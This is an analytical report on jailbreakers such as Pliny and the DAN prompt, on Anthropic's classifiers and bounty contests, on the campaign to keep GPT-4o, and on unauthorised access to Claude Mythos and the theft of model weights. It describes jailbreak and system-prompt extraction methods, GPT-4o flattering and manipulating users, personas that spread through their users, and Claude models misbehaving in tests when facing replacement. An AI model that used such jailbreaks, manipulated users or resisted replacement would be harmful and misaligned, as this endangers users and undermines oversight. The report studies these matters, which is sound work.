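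10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 applications on GitHub, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues examined 229 applications and counted only 14, or 6 per cent, all offering role-play or storytelling that was sexual or otherwise offensive, including one that imitated Hitler. The two groups plainly applied different standards for what was malicious, and 10a Labs again relied on an AI model's judgement. Both groups looked at published code, and some of the applications may have no users.

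The evidence about terrorism is anecdotal. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The person may have been boasting, and even a true claim would be evidence only of research. But if the person did use a model running on their own computer, its developer could not have noticed the misuse.

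## Jailbreakers and the reasons they give

Outsiders can get past a closed model's refusals only by prompting. People began doing this for fun as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, some of them have formed groups, won prize money and taken paid work from AI companies. The reasons they give include curiosity, enjoyment, worry about AI, and a dislike of secrecy or of being refused.

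### From DAN to organised groups

The word "jailbreak" was already used for iPhones, whose early owners broke Apple's restrictions to change the background image or install pirated software. Altering a phone took specialist knowledge, but anyone who can write a sentence can try to jailbreak a chatbot. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* cites a test with 92 people in which users without technical training succeeded.

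In the most famous early jailbreak, users asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". VICE's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* calls DAN the earliest known jailbreak of a GPT model. There were probably earlier ones, since people were exposing faults in each major new model within hours of its release.

Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up a website where visitors could post jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked. In February 2023 he added a newsletter, which he said had several thousand followers by April. Fortune (2023) described the people involved as anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors.

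Albert's main complaint was secrecy. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March without disclosing its training data or design. He told VICE that the problem was companies deciding the values of future models in private, not "GPT-4 saying bad words." He wanted OpenAI to explain its rules and let the public comment on them.

Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, jailbroke GPT-4 within two days of its release. He wanted OpenAI to recruit a larger and more varied group of testers and to start paying outsiders who found faults. When VICE tried his jailbreaks again a week later, some of the answers had become milder. Kumar found it harder to make the model produce hate speech about minorities and said, "that is great, work has been done". So he opposed how OpenAI was developing its models but didn't object to safeguards that worked.

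Jailbreakers soon formed organised groups. In May 2023 a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator started one called BASI on the chat service Discord. At first its members were Pliny and a handful of friends from Twitter, who set each other challenges. By December 2025 it had 40,000 members, according to the show notes for *Jailbreaking AGI*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, or more than 100,000, according to the host of another podcast that month. Joining takes little effort, so most members could be spectators. Pliny also led BT6, a group of 28 people that vetted its members for skill and integrity.

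### What jailbreakers told researchers

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* remains the most detailed study of why people jailbreak AI systems, although it dates from the first weeks of the hobby. In December 2022 and January 2023, its researchers approached the most active people in online discussions and asked them to suggest others. They interviewed 28 people by video, for a little under an hour on average. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the twelve people approached who were not men agreed to an interview.

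The researchers asked people what they did and why, and invited them to demonstrate it on screen. They then attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 interview passages and grouped the labels into themes. This approach, called grounded theory, is good for discovering what kinds of motive exist but can't establish how common each one is. The paper gives only rough quantities, using "most" for more than 14 participants and "many" for 7 to 13.

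Most participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another would wonder whether a model would do some particular thing, then spend an hour or two finding out. A third participant set challenges for friends and family, such as getting a model to suggest crimes.

Many also mentioned social credit. One participant had posted ChatGPT's version of a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it. Others had professional reasons. A few already attacked models for a living, and one hoped that "somebody" would "hire me to do this".

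Many also worried about the technology. One participant wanted to show people that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have it under control. This person wanted to know whether a company could stop its chatbot from saying racist things, because the same company might later need to control something far more dangerous. They didn't much care about the racist remarks themselves. Others were concerned about misinformation and automated hacking.

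The paper concludes that the activity is non-malicious, but this follows partly from how the researchers defined it. They studied people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they chose the term "red teaming", which they take to exclude malice. Only four participants had used that term. Much of what the participants did was also not red teaming in the usual sense, because no company had agreed to it. The researchers accept that participants would probably not have admitted to anything illegal.

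By 2026 attacking models had become an established profession as well as a hobby. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate collections of prompts for testing models. Their motives resembled those of other applied researchers. Some wanted to study the jailbreaks the public was using, while others wanted to fill a technical or regulatory gap. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues criticise these practitioners for paying too little attention to who is using a model and in what setting. A rude answer to someone who spent an hour provoking the model is much less serious than the same answer to a child, but the two may score the same on a test made up of single prompts.

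Neither study can show how many jailbreakers mean harm. A fraudster with a useful jailbreak has good reason to keep it quiet and would be unlikely to turn up in a sample of enthusiastic posters or professional testers. Hostile jailbreakers certainly exist. The Latent Space notes mention Anthropic's then-recent disclosure that someone had used a jailbroken Claude in real attacks. A developer's records of misuse would be better evidence about such people than interviews, though they would cover only people the developer had caught.

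### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny is anonymous, and interviewers have used both "he" and "they". He took his name from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who died after sailing towards the eruption of Vesuvius. According to VentureBeat (2024), he posted a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, about four hours after the model launched. He said in December 2025 that he had not yet come across a model he couldn't jailbreak (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript*, 2025).

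He told both interviewers that he was new to this kind of work, though TWiT's host suspected from his vocabulary that he had a background in hacking. His dates are also slightly inconsistent. In 2024 he said he had been jailbreaking for about nine months, but BASI was already a year old.

Some of his motives are competitive. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," he told VentureBeat. He described each new jailbreak as a personal victory over the researchers and resources he was up against. He also enjoys the results, and named Claude Opus as a favourite because he found it very funny.

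He has political reasons too. He told TWiT that information "wants to be free", an old hacker slogan, though he said there may be a few exceptions. He objects to AI companies acting as "arbiters" of morality and says he serves "the people first".

This belief also explains why he extracts and publishes system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives its model before a conversation starts. Pliny argues that more than a billion people now rely on these models to help them think, so users deserve an "ingredient list". This is a stronger argument than his general one for free information. If a company has instructed its model to favour certain opinions, users have a clear interest in knowing, and revealing that instruction doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

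Jailbreaking has brought Pliny work and recognition. He has done short contracts for AI companies and others, and in 2024 he said the companies that had contacted him were "quite impressed". A personal blog post, *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, reports that TIME listed him among the 100 most influential people in AI in 2025 and that Marc Andreessen, who had sent bitcoin to Truth Terminal, gave him an unrestricted grant. Pliny therefore benefits from publicity about how easily models break. He can still be sincere, and he has turned down money when he disliked the terms.

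### Liberating the model or its users

When Pliny explained why he jailbreaks models, he talked mainly about people. He thinks AI is becoming an "exocortex", an extension of the user's own mind. On this view, a company that restricts the model is restricting how its users can think. He also describes jailbreaking in terms that sound like concern for the model, calling it "liberating the AI" and telling TWiT that his real message to the companies was "set him free".

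He does take the model's side to some extent. He told VentureBeat that removing the "chains" from AI systems would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. This assumes that such an AI might resent how people had treated it, though avoiding a conflict would also benefit humans. He also described forming bonds with an "alien intelligence". Once, a voice model kept telling him that it was trapped and wanted him to feel its pain. The experience stayed with him, but he brought it up as an example of "AI psychosis", in which some people lose touch with reality after intense conversations with chatbots, rather than as evidence that the model was suffering.

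A jailbreak would be a poor way to free a model, because the model will normally still refuse the next user. During the jailbroken conversation, it is still following instructions, just from a different person. If a model did have values, tricking it into acting against them would be closer to manipulation than to rescue. Lemoine asked Google to seek LaMDA's consent, but Pliny didn't suggest in either interview that jailbreakers should seek a model's consent.

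The early hobbyists rarely spoke of liberation. The participants in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* most often compared the model to a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to slip past. A few of their comparisons did cast the model as a captive or servant, but the human usually gave the orders. One participant talked about subjugating the models, then asked the researchers to keep the remark anonymous.

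### Are safeguards "security theater"?

The Latent Space notes on Pliny's views describe AI safeguards as security theater, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them. He made the same argument at greater length on TWiT, where he said he had jailbroken every model on its first day. Even if a company stopped him, he argued, a malicious person could switch to an open-weight model and remove its refusals. He also said the safeguards obstruct legitimate users. He gave the example of a chemistry professor who could no longer use Claude for harmless research because its classifier kept blocking him, until Pliny got the information out for him.

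Pliny would rather prevent harm in the physical world. To stop people making methamphetamine, for instance, he would restrict sales of the ingredients, as governments already do. This is sensible, but it doesn't prevent companies from also training their models to refuse. The approach also fails for malware, which needs no physical ingredients and which Pliny himself gave as an example of what someone could make with an unlocked open-weight model.

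Pliny's argument about open-weight models is better, but it depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. He conceded that it "would be a different story maybe" if the companies were well ahead. Closed models are still more capable on average. When a closed model has a dangerous ability that no open model has, a safeguard that delays its misuse by several months gives governments and other defenders time to prepare.

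Developers reply that they can make the most dangerous kinds of misuse much harder without blocking every jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes one such system, whose classifiers follow a written list of what is and isn't allowed, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

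That is a large reduction, but a 4.4 per cent success rate still matters if someone is willing to keep trying. If each attempt were independent, it would take sixteen attempts to have a better than even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.956¹⁶ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, since a method that fails once will often fail again. An attacker who sets off the classifiers repeatedly may also lose their account.

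One forbidden answer is also rarely enough to build a weapon. A novice would need help with many steps, and would need a new jailbreak for each one unless a single jailbreak worked for all of them. This is why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, the concern is that they could let non-experts carry out complex scientific processes they otherwise couldn't.

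Pliny's record is weaker evidence against this kind of safeguard. He told TWiT that he likes to check a jailbreak by asking for a methamphetamine recipe, because he can quickly tell whether the answer is right. A model that gives him one has failed to do what its developer wanted, but it might still block most of a long series of questions about nerve agents, a topic its developer would have guarded more heavily.

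The two sides were still arguing in June 2026, when Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic denied that his examples proved it, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that month that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos. He also quoted a news report's statement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks might be impossible. Both claims could be true, because some attacks can get past a safeguard even if no single attack unlocks everything.

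### Bounties, contests and legal protection

In 2023, Kumar had asked for a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report faults. Anthropic has since run several such programmes. In one, it gave independent jailbreakers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of them. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months.

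A public contest followed from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats. They faced eight levels, each with a question related to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person to pass every level with one universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to do it with several different ones. It paid $55,000 to four teams. One had found a universal jailbreak, one had come close, and two had used several jailbreaks.

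That spring, in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic announced an invitation-only test of an unreleased version of the system and raised the top reward to $25,000.

A contest doesn't need to involve dangerous information. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* describes one called HackAPrompt, in which the aim at almost every level was to make a model print a harmless phrase that its instructions were meant to prevent. This is safer, though people may attack a model differently when the goal is a harmless phrase rather than something they want to know.

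Contests like these offer a puzzle, money, a ranking and something to show an employer, which suits most of the motives jailbreakers describe. But they don't satisfy people who think the results should be public. Pliny tried the February demo, and a fault in its interface let him move through the levels without jailbreaking the model. According to Latent Space, he then sat out the $30,000 bounty. He complained of faulty judging and changing rules, and wanted the contest data to be open.

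His complaint about who benefits was reasonable. The $55,000 in prizes came to at most about 18 cents per chat, and most entrants got nothing. But the data included successful ways to get a model to answer questions about weapons, and publishing them while similar models were in use would have been reckless. Anthropic could publish the failed attempts, or release the successful ones once they no longer worked.

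Nobody has shown how many people a bounty diverts from doing something worse. Without the prize, some contestants would have posted their jailbreaks online, and others might never have attacked a model. A criminal who can earn more from a jailbreak than the bounty pays has no financial reason to submit it.

Researchers who find a fault outside a contest also need some assurance that reporting it won't get them into trouble. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who look for faults in good faith and follow certain rules. A company that invites someone to attack its model permits this only within the limits of the programme. Someone who jailbreaks the ordinary product uninvited may be breaking its terms of use, even with good intentions.

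In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that he knew of no clear laws on jailbreaking and thought "a reasonable amount of concern" was wise. AI companies had warned him but not banned him. By December 2025 he had apparently been banned a few times, though he thought most companies saw his work as free data. A famous jailbreaker can probably cope with a ban more easily than a student whose research depends on one account. A safe harbour would help the student, but it wouldn't provide access to models without safeguards, which Pliny says even well-known independent researchers struggle to get.

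### Publishing a jailbreak or reporting it

Reporting a jailbreak privately gives the developer a chance to fix it before many other people learn of it, while posting it publicly makes it available to everyone at once, including people who could never have found it themselves. In ordinary software security, researchers often compromise by telling the company first and publishing after an agreed delay.

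There are respectable reasons to publish jailbreaks. Users learn that a safeguard is weaker than the company has suggested, other researchers can check the claim, and the company comes under pressure to act. One participant in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* had collected and annotated other people's jailbreaks in a blog post, which spread the techniques but also helped readers understand them. The participant recalled only one complaint, from someone who thought the post encouraged more people to jailbreak.

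Pliny says that he has made plenty of private reports to companies, but he also posts jailbreaks for anyone to copy. He told VentureBeat that this was a public service because it helped to find dangerous faults "before they get out of hand". That defence would be more convincing if companies could fix the faults quickly, but by his own account, some of his techniques still worked a year after he published them, occasionally on models he had never tried before. Private reporting might not have led to a fix in those cases either, but far fewer people would have learned the technique.

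## The campaign to keep GPT-4o, 2025–2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it within days because users protested so strongly. It removed the model permanently in February 2026. Most campaigners wanted to keep using GPT-4o. Some asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, and a few argued that it had interests of its own. Thousands of people spoke up for GPT-4o, unlike Lemoine's almost solitary effort on behalf of LaMDA.

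### Removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. Many users liked its warm manner, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter people. Later that year several families sued the company, and seven lawsuits filed in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*.

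On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, which some users did not find funny. After users protested, OpenAI gave the model back to paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

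In late September users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes switched to a different model when a conversation became emotional, even if they had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this and described it as a safety measure. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports the company's reason, that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on any given day.

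Campaigners replied that free users could not choose GPT-4o, so counting them made demand look smaller than it was. They put ChatGPT's total at about 800 million users. If OpenAI calculated its 0.1 per cent from that total, it would still be about 800,000 people.

Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Software developers could still pay to use certain versions through OpenAI's API, which connects other programs to its models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

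### From access to the weights

The largest petition asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available. Its organisers began collecting signatures in April 2025, before the first removal, and had 23,930 by October 2026. Requests for the weights came mainly after the retirement announcement and attracted far fewer people. One petition, *Save GPT-4o*, asked for the weights to be released under a non-commercial research licence and had 472 signatures by October. Another, *Open Source GPT-4o*, argued that the model was an assistive technology for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism. Damore (2026), in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, counted 1,234 signatures the day after the retirement. Even if nobody signed both, the two petitions together had only about 7 per cent as many signatories as the petition for access.

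The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) demanded renewed access to GPT-4o, its text-only weights and an apology. Campaigners called the model "a public utility, not just a private asset". They threatened to cancel their subscriptions together on 13 February, and asked the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate OpenAI. Users in China, where ChatGPT is blocked, wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

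The requests became more modest over time. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version or, if it had not decided whether to do so, at least to promise not to delete them. In October a longtime campaigner known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release the finished model but keep its training data and methods private. He compared this to sharing a dish without the recipe. ITHome reports that OpenAI had not responded.

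The coalition argued that publication would be safe because OpenAI's 2024 assessment had rated GPT-4o a low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous action. This argument is reasonable for weapons and hacking, especially now that people can download more capable models. But the same assessment rated persuasion a medium risk, and the lawsuits concern emotional influence. If the weights were public, OpenAI could not correct a version that encouraged a vulnerable person's delusions. Some campaigners wanted the model "uncensored" and would presumably see OpenAI's lack of control as an advantage.

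Publishing GPT-4o's weights might also disappoint many of the campaigners. *Open Source GPT-4o* guessed that the model had between 200 and 500 billion parameters. OpenAI has never confirmed its size, but a model that large would not run on an ordinary home computer. Most users would need a company to host it, and that company could also change it or shut it down.

### What the campaigners said they wanted

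*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the campaign as a grief reaction driven by attachment rather than a rational judgement that users had lost something useful. Two studies of the campaigners' posts suggest this description is too simple.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post, and they agreed closely. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described practical dependence on it, for example in a creative business. These figures include the 6 per cent that expressed both. Well over half the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

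Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had written. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and about 27,600 made a specific demand.

| Motive | Lai, August 2025 | Wu, August 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 27 per cent of posts | 37 per cent of posts that gave a reason |
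| Practical dependence | 13 per cent of posts | 11 per cent of posts that gave a reason, including some about shared history with the model |
| Consumer choice and fair treatment | At least 5 per cent of posts explicitly complained of losing a choice | 29 per cent of posts that gave a reason |
| The model's own interests | Not counted separately | Part of a category covering 12 per cent of posts that made a demand |

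The two columns are not directly comparable, because the studies defined their categories differently and Wu's percentages leave out posts that gave no reason or made no demand. Still, attachment was the most common motive in both studies, though it did not account for most of the posts in either.

Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28 per cent against 15 per cent). Among posts with words such as "forced", of which there were only 31, the share was 52 per cent. Lai presents the pattern as an association, not proof of a cause, but the campaigners cite it in their press release as proof that the uprising was "mathematically predictable".

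Concern for the model itself is the category most relevant to the risk of theft, but neither study isolates it. Wu's category of "rights and welfare" combines the moral status of AI with users' digital rights and respect for human relationships with AI. Individual posts are also hard to classify, because someone who begs OpenAI not to "kill" GPT-4o may believe that it can die or may just be upset about losing it.

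Wu counted 976 posts, or 3.5 per cent of those that made a demand, that called for long-term preservation or independent use, including open weights. About a quarter of the 976 appealed to the public good, about a quarter to users' rights, and 15 per cent to trust or a relationship with the model. So the people who wanted GPT-4o outside OpenAI's control often argued more like Presser, who spread LLaMA, than like Lemoine.

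Both studies have serious limits. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each on average. People who use a campaign's hashtag also probably care more than the typical user. Wu checked the AI's coding of reasons against one person's reading of 200 posts and found moderately good agreement, but has not yet reported a similar check for demands.

The campaigners' own survey of 604 people is even weaker evidence. Of the respondents who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 47 per cent said their therapist viewed this positively, but the therapists did not take part.

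### Personas that recruit their users

In September 2025 Adele Lopez described a stranger kind of attachment in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It drew on posts by Reddit users who believed that a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had awakened as a particular character. The character often had a name and talked about spirals and recursion. Some of these users spent a lot of time posting the character's messages. They published manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and shared texts meant to produce a similar character in other people's chats.

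Lopez called these personas parasitic because they spread through their users' efforts, sometimes harming those users. A persona can spread this way without having a plan. A model that tends to agree with people can help a lonely or mystical user develop a character, and the user may be moved enough to share it. Texts that produce compelling characters will then spread further than others.

Her account usefully describes something that happened, but it can't show how common it was. She relied on public posts, and people who quietly lost interest would have left little trace. Without the full conversations, it is also hard to tell how much the user had steered the model, or even who wrote a given post. Some posts may have been fiction or jokes.

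*Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its retirement. The GPT-4o campaign is consistent with this, although people also campaign to keep discontinued software that has no personality.

Where users believe a persona resides affects what they would want to save. People who share texts to recreate a character treat it as portable, so they don't need the weights. But one user in Lai's study wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The organisers of *Open Source GPT-4o* planned to publish guides to recreating the model's style on existing open-weight models, which is lawful and much easier than obtaining the original. Someone who agrees with Rui's user would consider the result an imitation.

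### AI-rights groups and public opinion

The United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) grew out of conversations with GPT-4o. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, had founded it with a chatbot persona called Maya and described its leadership as three humans and seven AIs. Maya told the newspaper that the group did not claim all AIs were conscious, but wanted to protect any conscious ones from deletion and forced obedience. UFAIR is tiny, and its known work is advocacy. Its claim to be led by AIs is doubtful, like Lemoine's interview with LaMDA, because a chatbot will readily play the part its user proposes.

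The general public is more open to the idea than the size of such groups suggests. In a 2023 survey of American adults by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, one in five thought that some existing AI was sentient, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on building sentient AI. The question about rights concerned AI that really was sentient, so the 38 per cent did not necessarily want rights for ChatGPT.

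Survey results also depend on the question asked. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of conscious experience, and 67 per cent gave it more than the lowest score. That figure includes people who thought consciousness barely possible as well as those convinced of it. Neither survey asked whether people would break the law to help an AI.

### The comparison with animal rights

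The GPT-4o campaigners' publicly reported methods were petitions, cancelled subscriptions, letters, complaints to regulators and a vigil. Lai and Wu studied posts under a public hashtag. Their studies can't rule out an attempt to steal the model's weights, because someone planning a theft would be unlikely to announce it there. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed weight theft, but that finding only extends to December 2025, before GPT-4o's final retirement.

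Animal-rights activism shows how a small group can split from a mostly lawful movement. In Britain in the early 1970s, a few people who had been disrupting hunts began damaging hunters' vehicles, and in 1973 they set fire to a laboratory under construction. One of them, Ronnie Lee, founded the Animal Liberation Front in 1976 after his release from prison. Break-ins spread to other countries, and in 1985 raiders took more than 460 animals from the University of California, Riverside.

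Some of the same conditions exist for AI. A person may be convinced that a company is harming a being that cannot leave, and may see lawful protest fail. The GPT-4o campaign won in August 2025 but later lost. Mockery may also harden people's views. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped "it dies soon", and campaigners were still quoting him three months later.

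However, the raiders could be confident that animals feel pain, and it is much less certain that language models do. The raiders could also remove an animal from the place where it was suffering, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The theft would not end the original's confinement or stop the company from deleting it. At best, it would preserve another copy, which might not be the same individual.

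A few people with tools could break into a poorly guarded laboratory, but taking GPT-4o would require either an insider with access to the weights or considerable hacking skill, and then enough hardware to run the model. These requirements rule out nearly everyone who signed a petition, though a company's own staff may include someone who sympathises. A jailbreak would not help, because it cannot bring back a model that the developer has switched off.

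A stolen model could also do more damage than a rescued animal if the thief published the weights, even out of kindness.

Raiders sometimes took evidence instead of animals. In 1984 activists stole about 60 hours of video from a head-injury laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The footage showed how researchers treated baboons, and it led the government to cut off the laboratory's funding. An insider who wanted to help AIs might similarly leak documents about how a company treats its models, which would be closer to what Lemoine did.

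### Preservation and "seemingly conscious" AI

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its released models. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included the value of old models to users and researchers, the possibility that models have interests, and safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

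*Save GPT-4o* cites this commitment as a precedent. The commitment is a good precedent for the coalition's request that OpenAI promise not to delete the weights, but not for publishing them, because Anthropic did not offer to publish its own. Storing a model costs very little compared with running it for the public, so OpenAI could make the same promise without making GPT-4o available again.

Such a promise would probably weaken one motive for theft, the fear that a model will soon be deleted. Someone who believes that deleting a model kills it would no longer have to act before a deadline, and could hope that a later government or a better understanding of consciousness would change the company's mind. The promise would do little for people who miss a companion, because a model in storage can't talk to them. The company would also have to guard the old weights for as long as it kept them,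 because someone could still steal them.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, would rather prevent the attachment from forming. In August 2025, less than two weeks after the first removal of GPT-4o, he published an essay arguing that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a person". He saw no evidence that current systems were conscious, but he worried that developers could soon build one that seemed conscious, and that many people would then campaign for its rights, welfare and even citizenship. He wanted companies to avoid claiming that their AIs were conscious and to design them not to seem conscious.

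This might reduce the number of people who, like Lemoine, come to believe a chatbot is conscious. But people can become attached to a chatbot without believing that, and many of GPT-4o's users valued its humour, its patience or its help with their work. To prevent attachment altogether, a company would have to remove much of what they liked, and competitors could offer it instead. The argument can also backfire, as in the campaigners' press release, which portrays Suleyman's warning as the start of an effort to dismiss grieving users as mentally ill.

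Lai's findings suggest that a more ordinary remedy, longer notice and a period of optional access, might calm many of the users who felt that OpenAI had forced the change on them. These users were more likely to frame their complaint as a matter of rights. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026, although campaigners say that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "plenty". Better notice would not satisfy someone who believes that the model is a person and that the company is wrong to confine it. That person would still see a preserved model as a prisoner, and might see training a model not to seem conscious as a way of silencing it.

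## Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, and what stealing its weights would take

On 7 April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord group began using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding ways into computer systems. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used the model on the servers where it was already running, and there is no sign that they had its weights. Stealing the weights would have been much harder, and Anthropic could not have undone the theft.

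### How the group got in

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on the day the group gained access. The company had used the model to find a security fault that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The same skill would help an attacker, so Anthropic offered the model only to about 40 companies and other institutions, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. It called this programme Project Glasswing and presented it as a head start for defenders.

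Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the intrusion public on 21 April. Its source asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the source's account.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that a small number of outside companies help Anthropic develop its models. One member of the group worked for one of these companies and had access to the computer system that Anthropic reserves for them.

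The group guessed Mythos's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hackers had taken that information from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromised open-source tool. A weakness in one company's software thus helped expose Mercor's data, which helped someone at a third company find Mythos. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known.

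Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the group built simple websites with it and claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. This looks like curiosity, probably with some pleasure in trying a model that hardly anyone else could use. According to Tom's Hardware, though, the group chose its tasks to avoid Anthropic's attention. Both explanations could be true, since people who only wanted to play with the model would also want to keep their access.

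The screenshots and demonstration are good evidence that the group had access, but they can't show everything it did in the two weeks before Bloomberg's report. The source, who feared reprisal, also had a reason to describe the group's behaviour favourably. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group could still use the model when the story came out, so its members had evidently kept using the fault they found instead of getting Anthropic to close it.

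Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment or compromised Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a long account of its security work that August, does not mention the episode, so it is unclear when the group lost access and whether anyone else had used the same route.

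David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the intrusion was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That argument is persuasive. He also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. This is a guess, but a reasonable one to plan for, because a spy who found the same route would have had no reason to show it to a journalist.

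### Using a model and holding its weights

The Discord group used Mythos by sending requests to somebody else's computers, and whoever controlled those computers or the contractor's account could cut off its access. Fortune's headline described the group as having leaked Mythos, but the LLaMA leak was different because the people who downloaded that model could keep it forever. Anthropic showed how quickly a developer can cut off access in June 2026, when it disabled two later models for all its customers after receiving a government order (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

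People who lose access to a model keep the answers it has already given them. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. If the group had wanted to attack Firefox users, it might have found some of the same vulnerabilities before Mozilla fixed them. Two weeks with such a model could be enough to do serious harm, though the group seems to have spent that time on websites.

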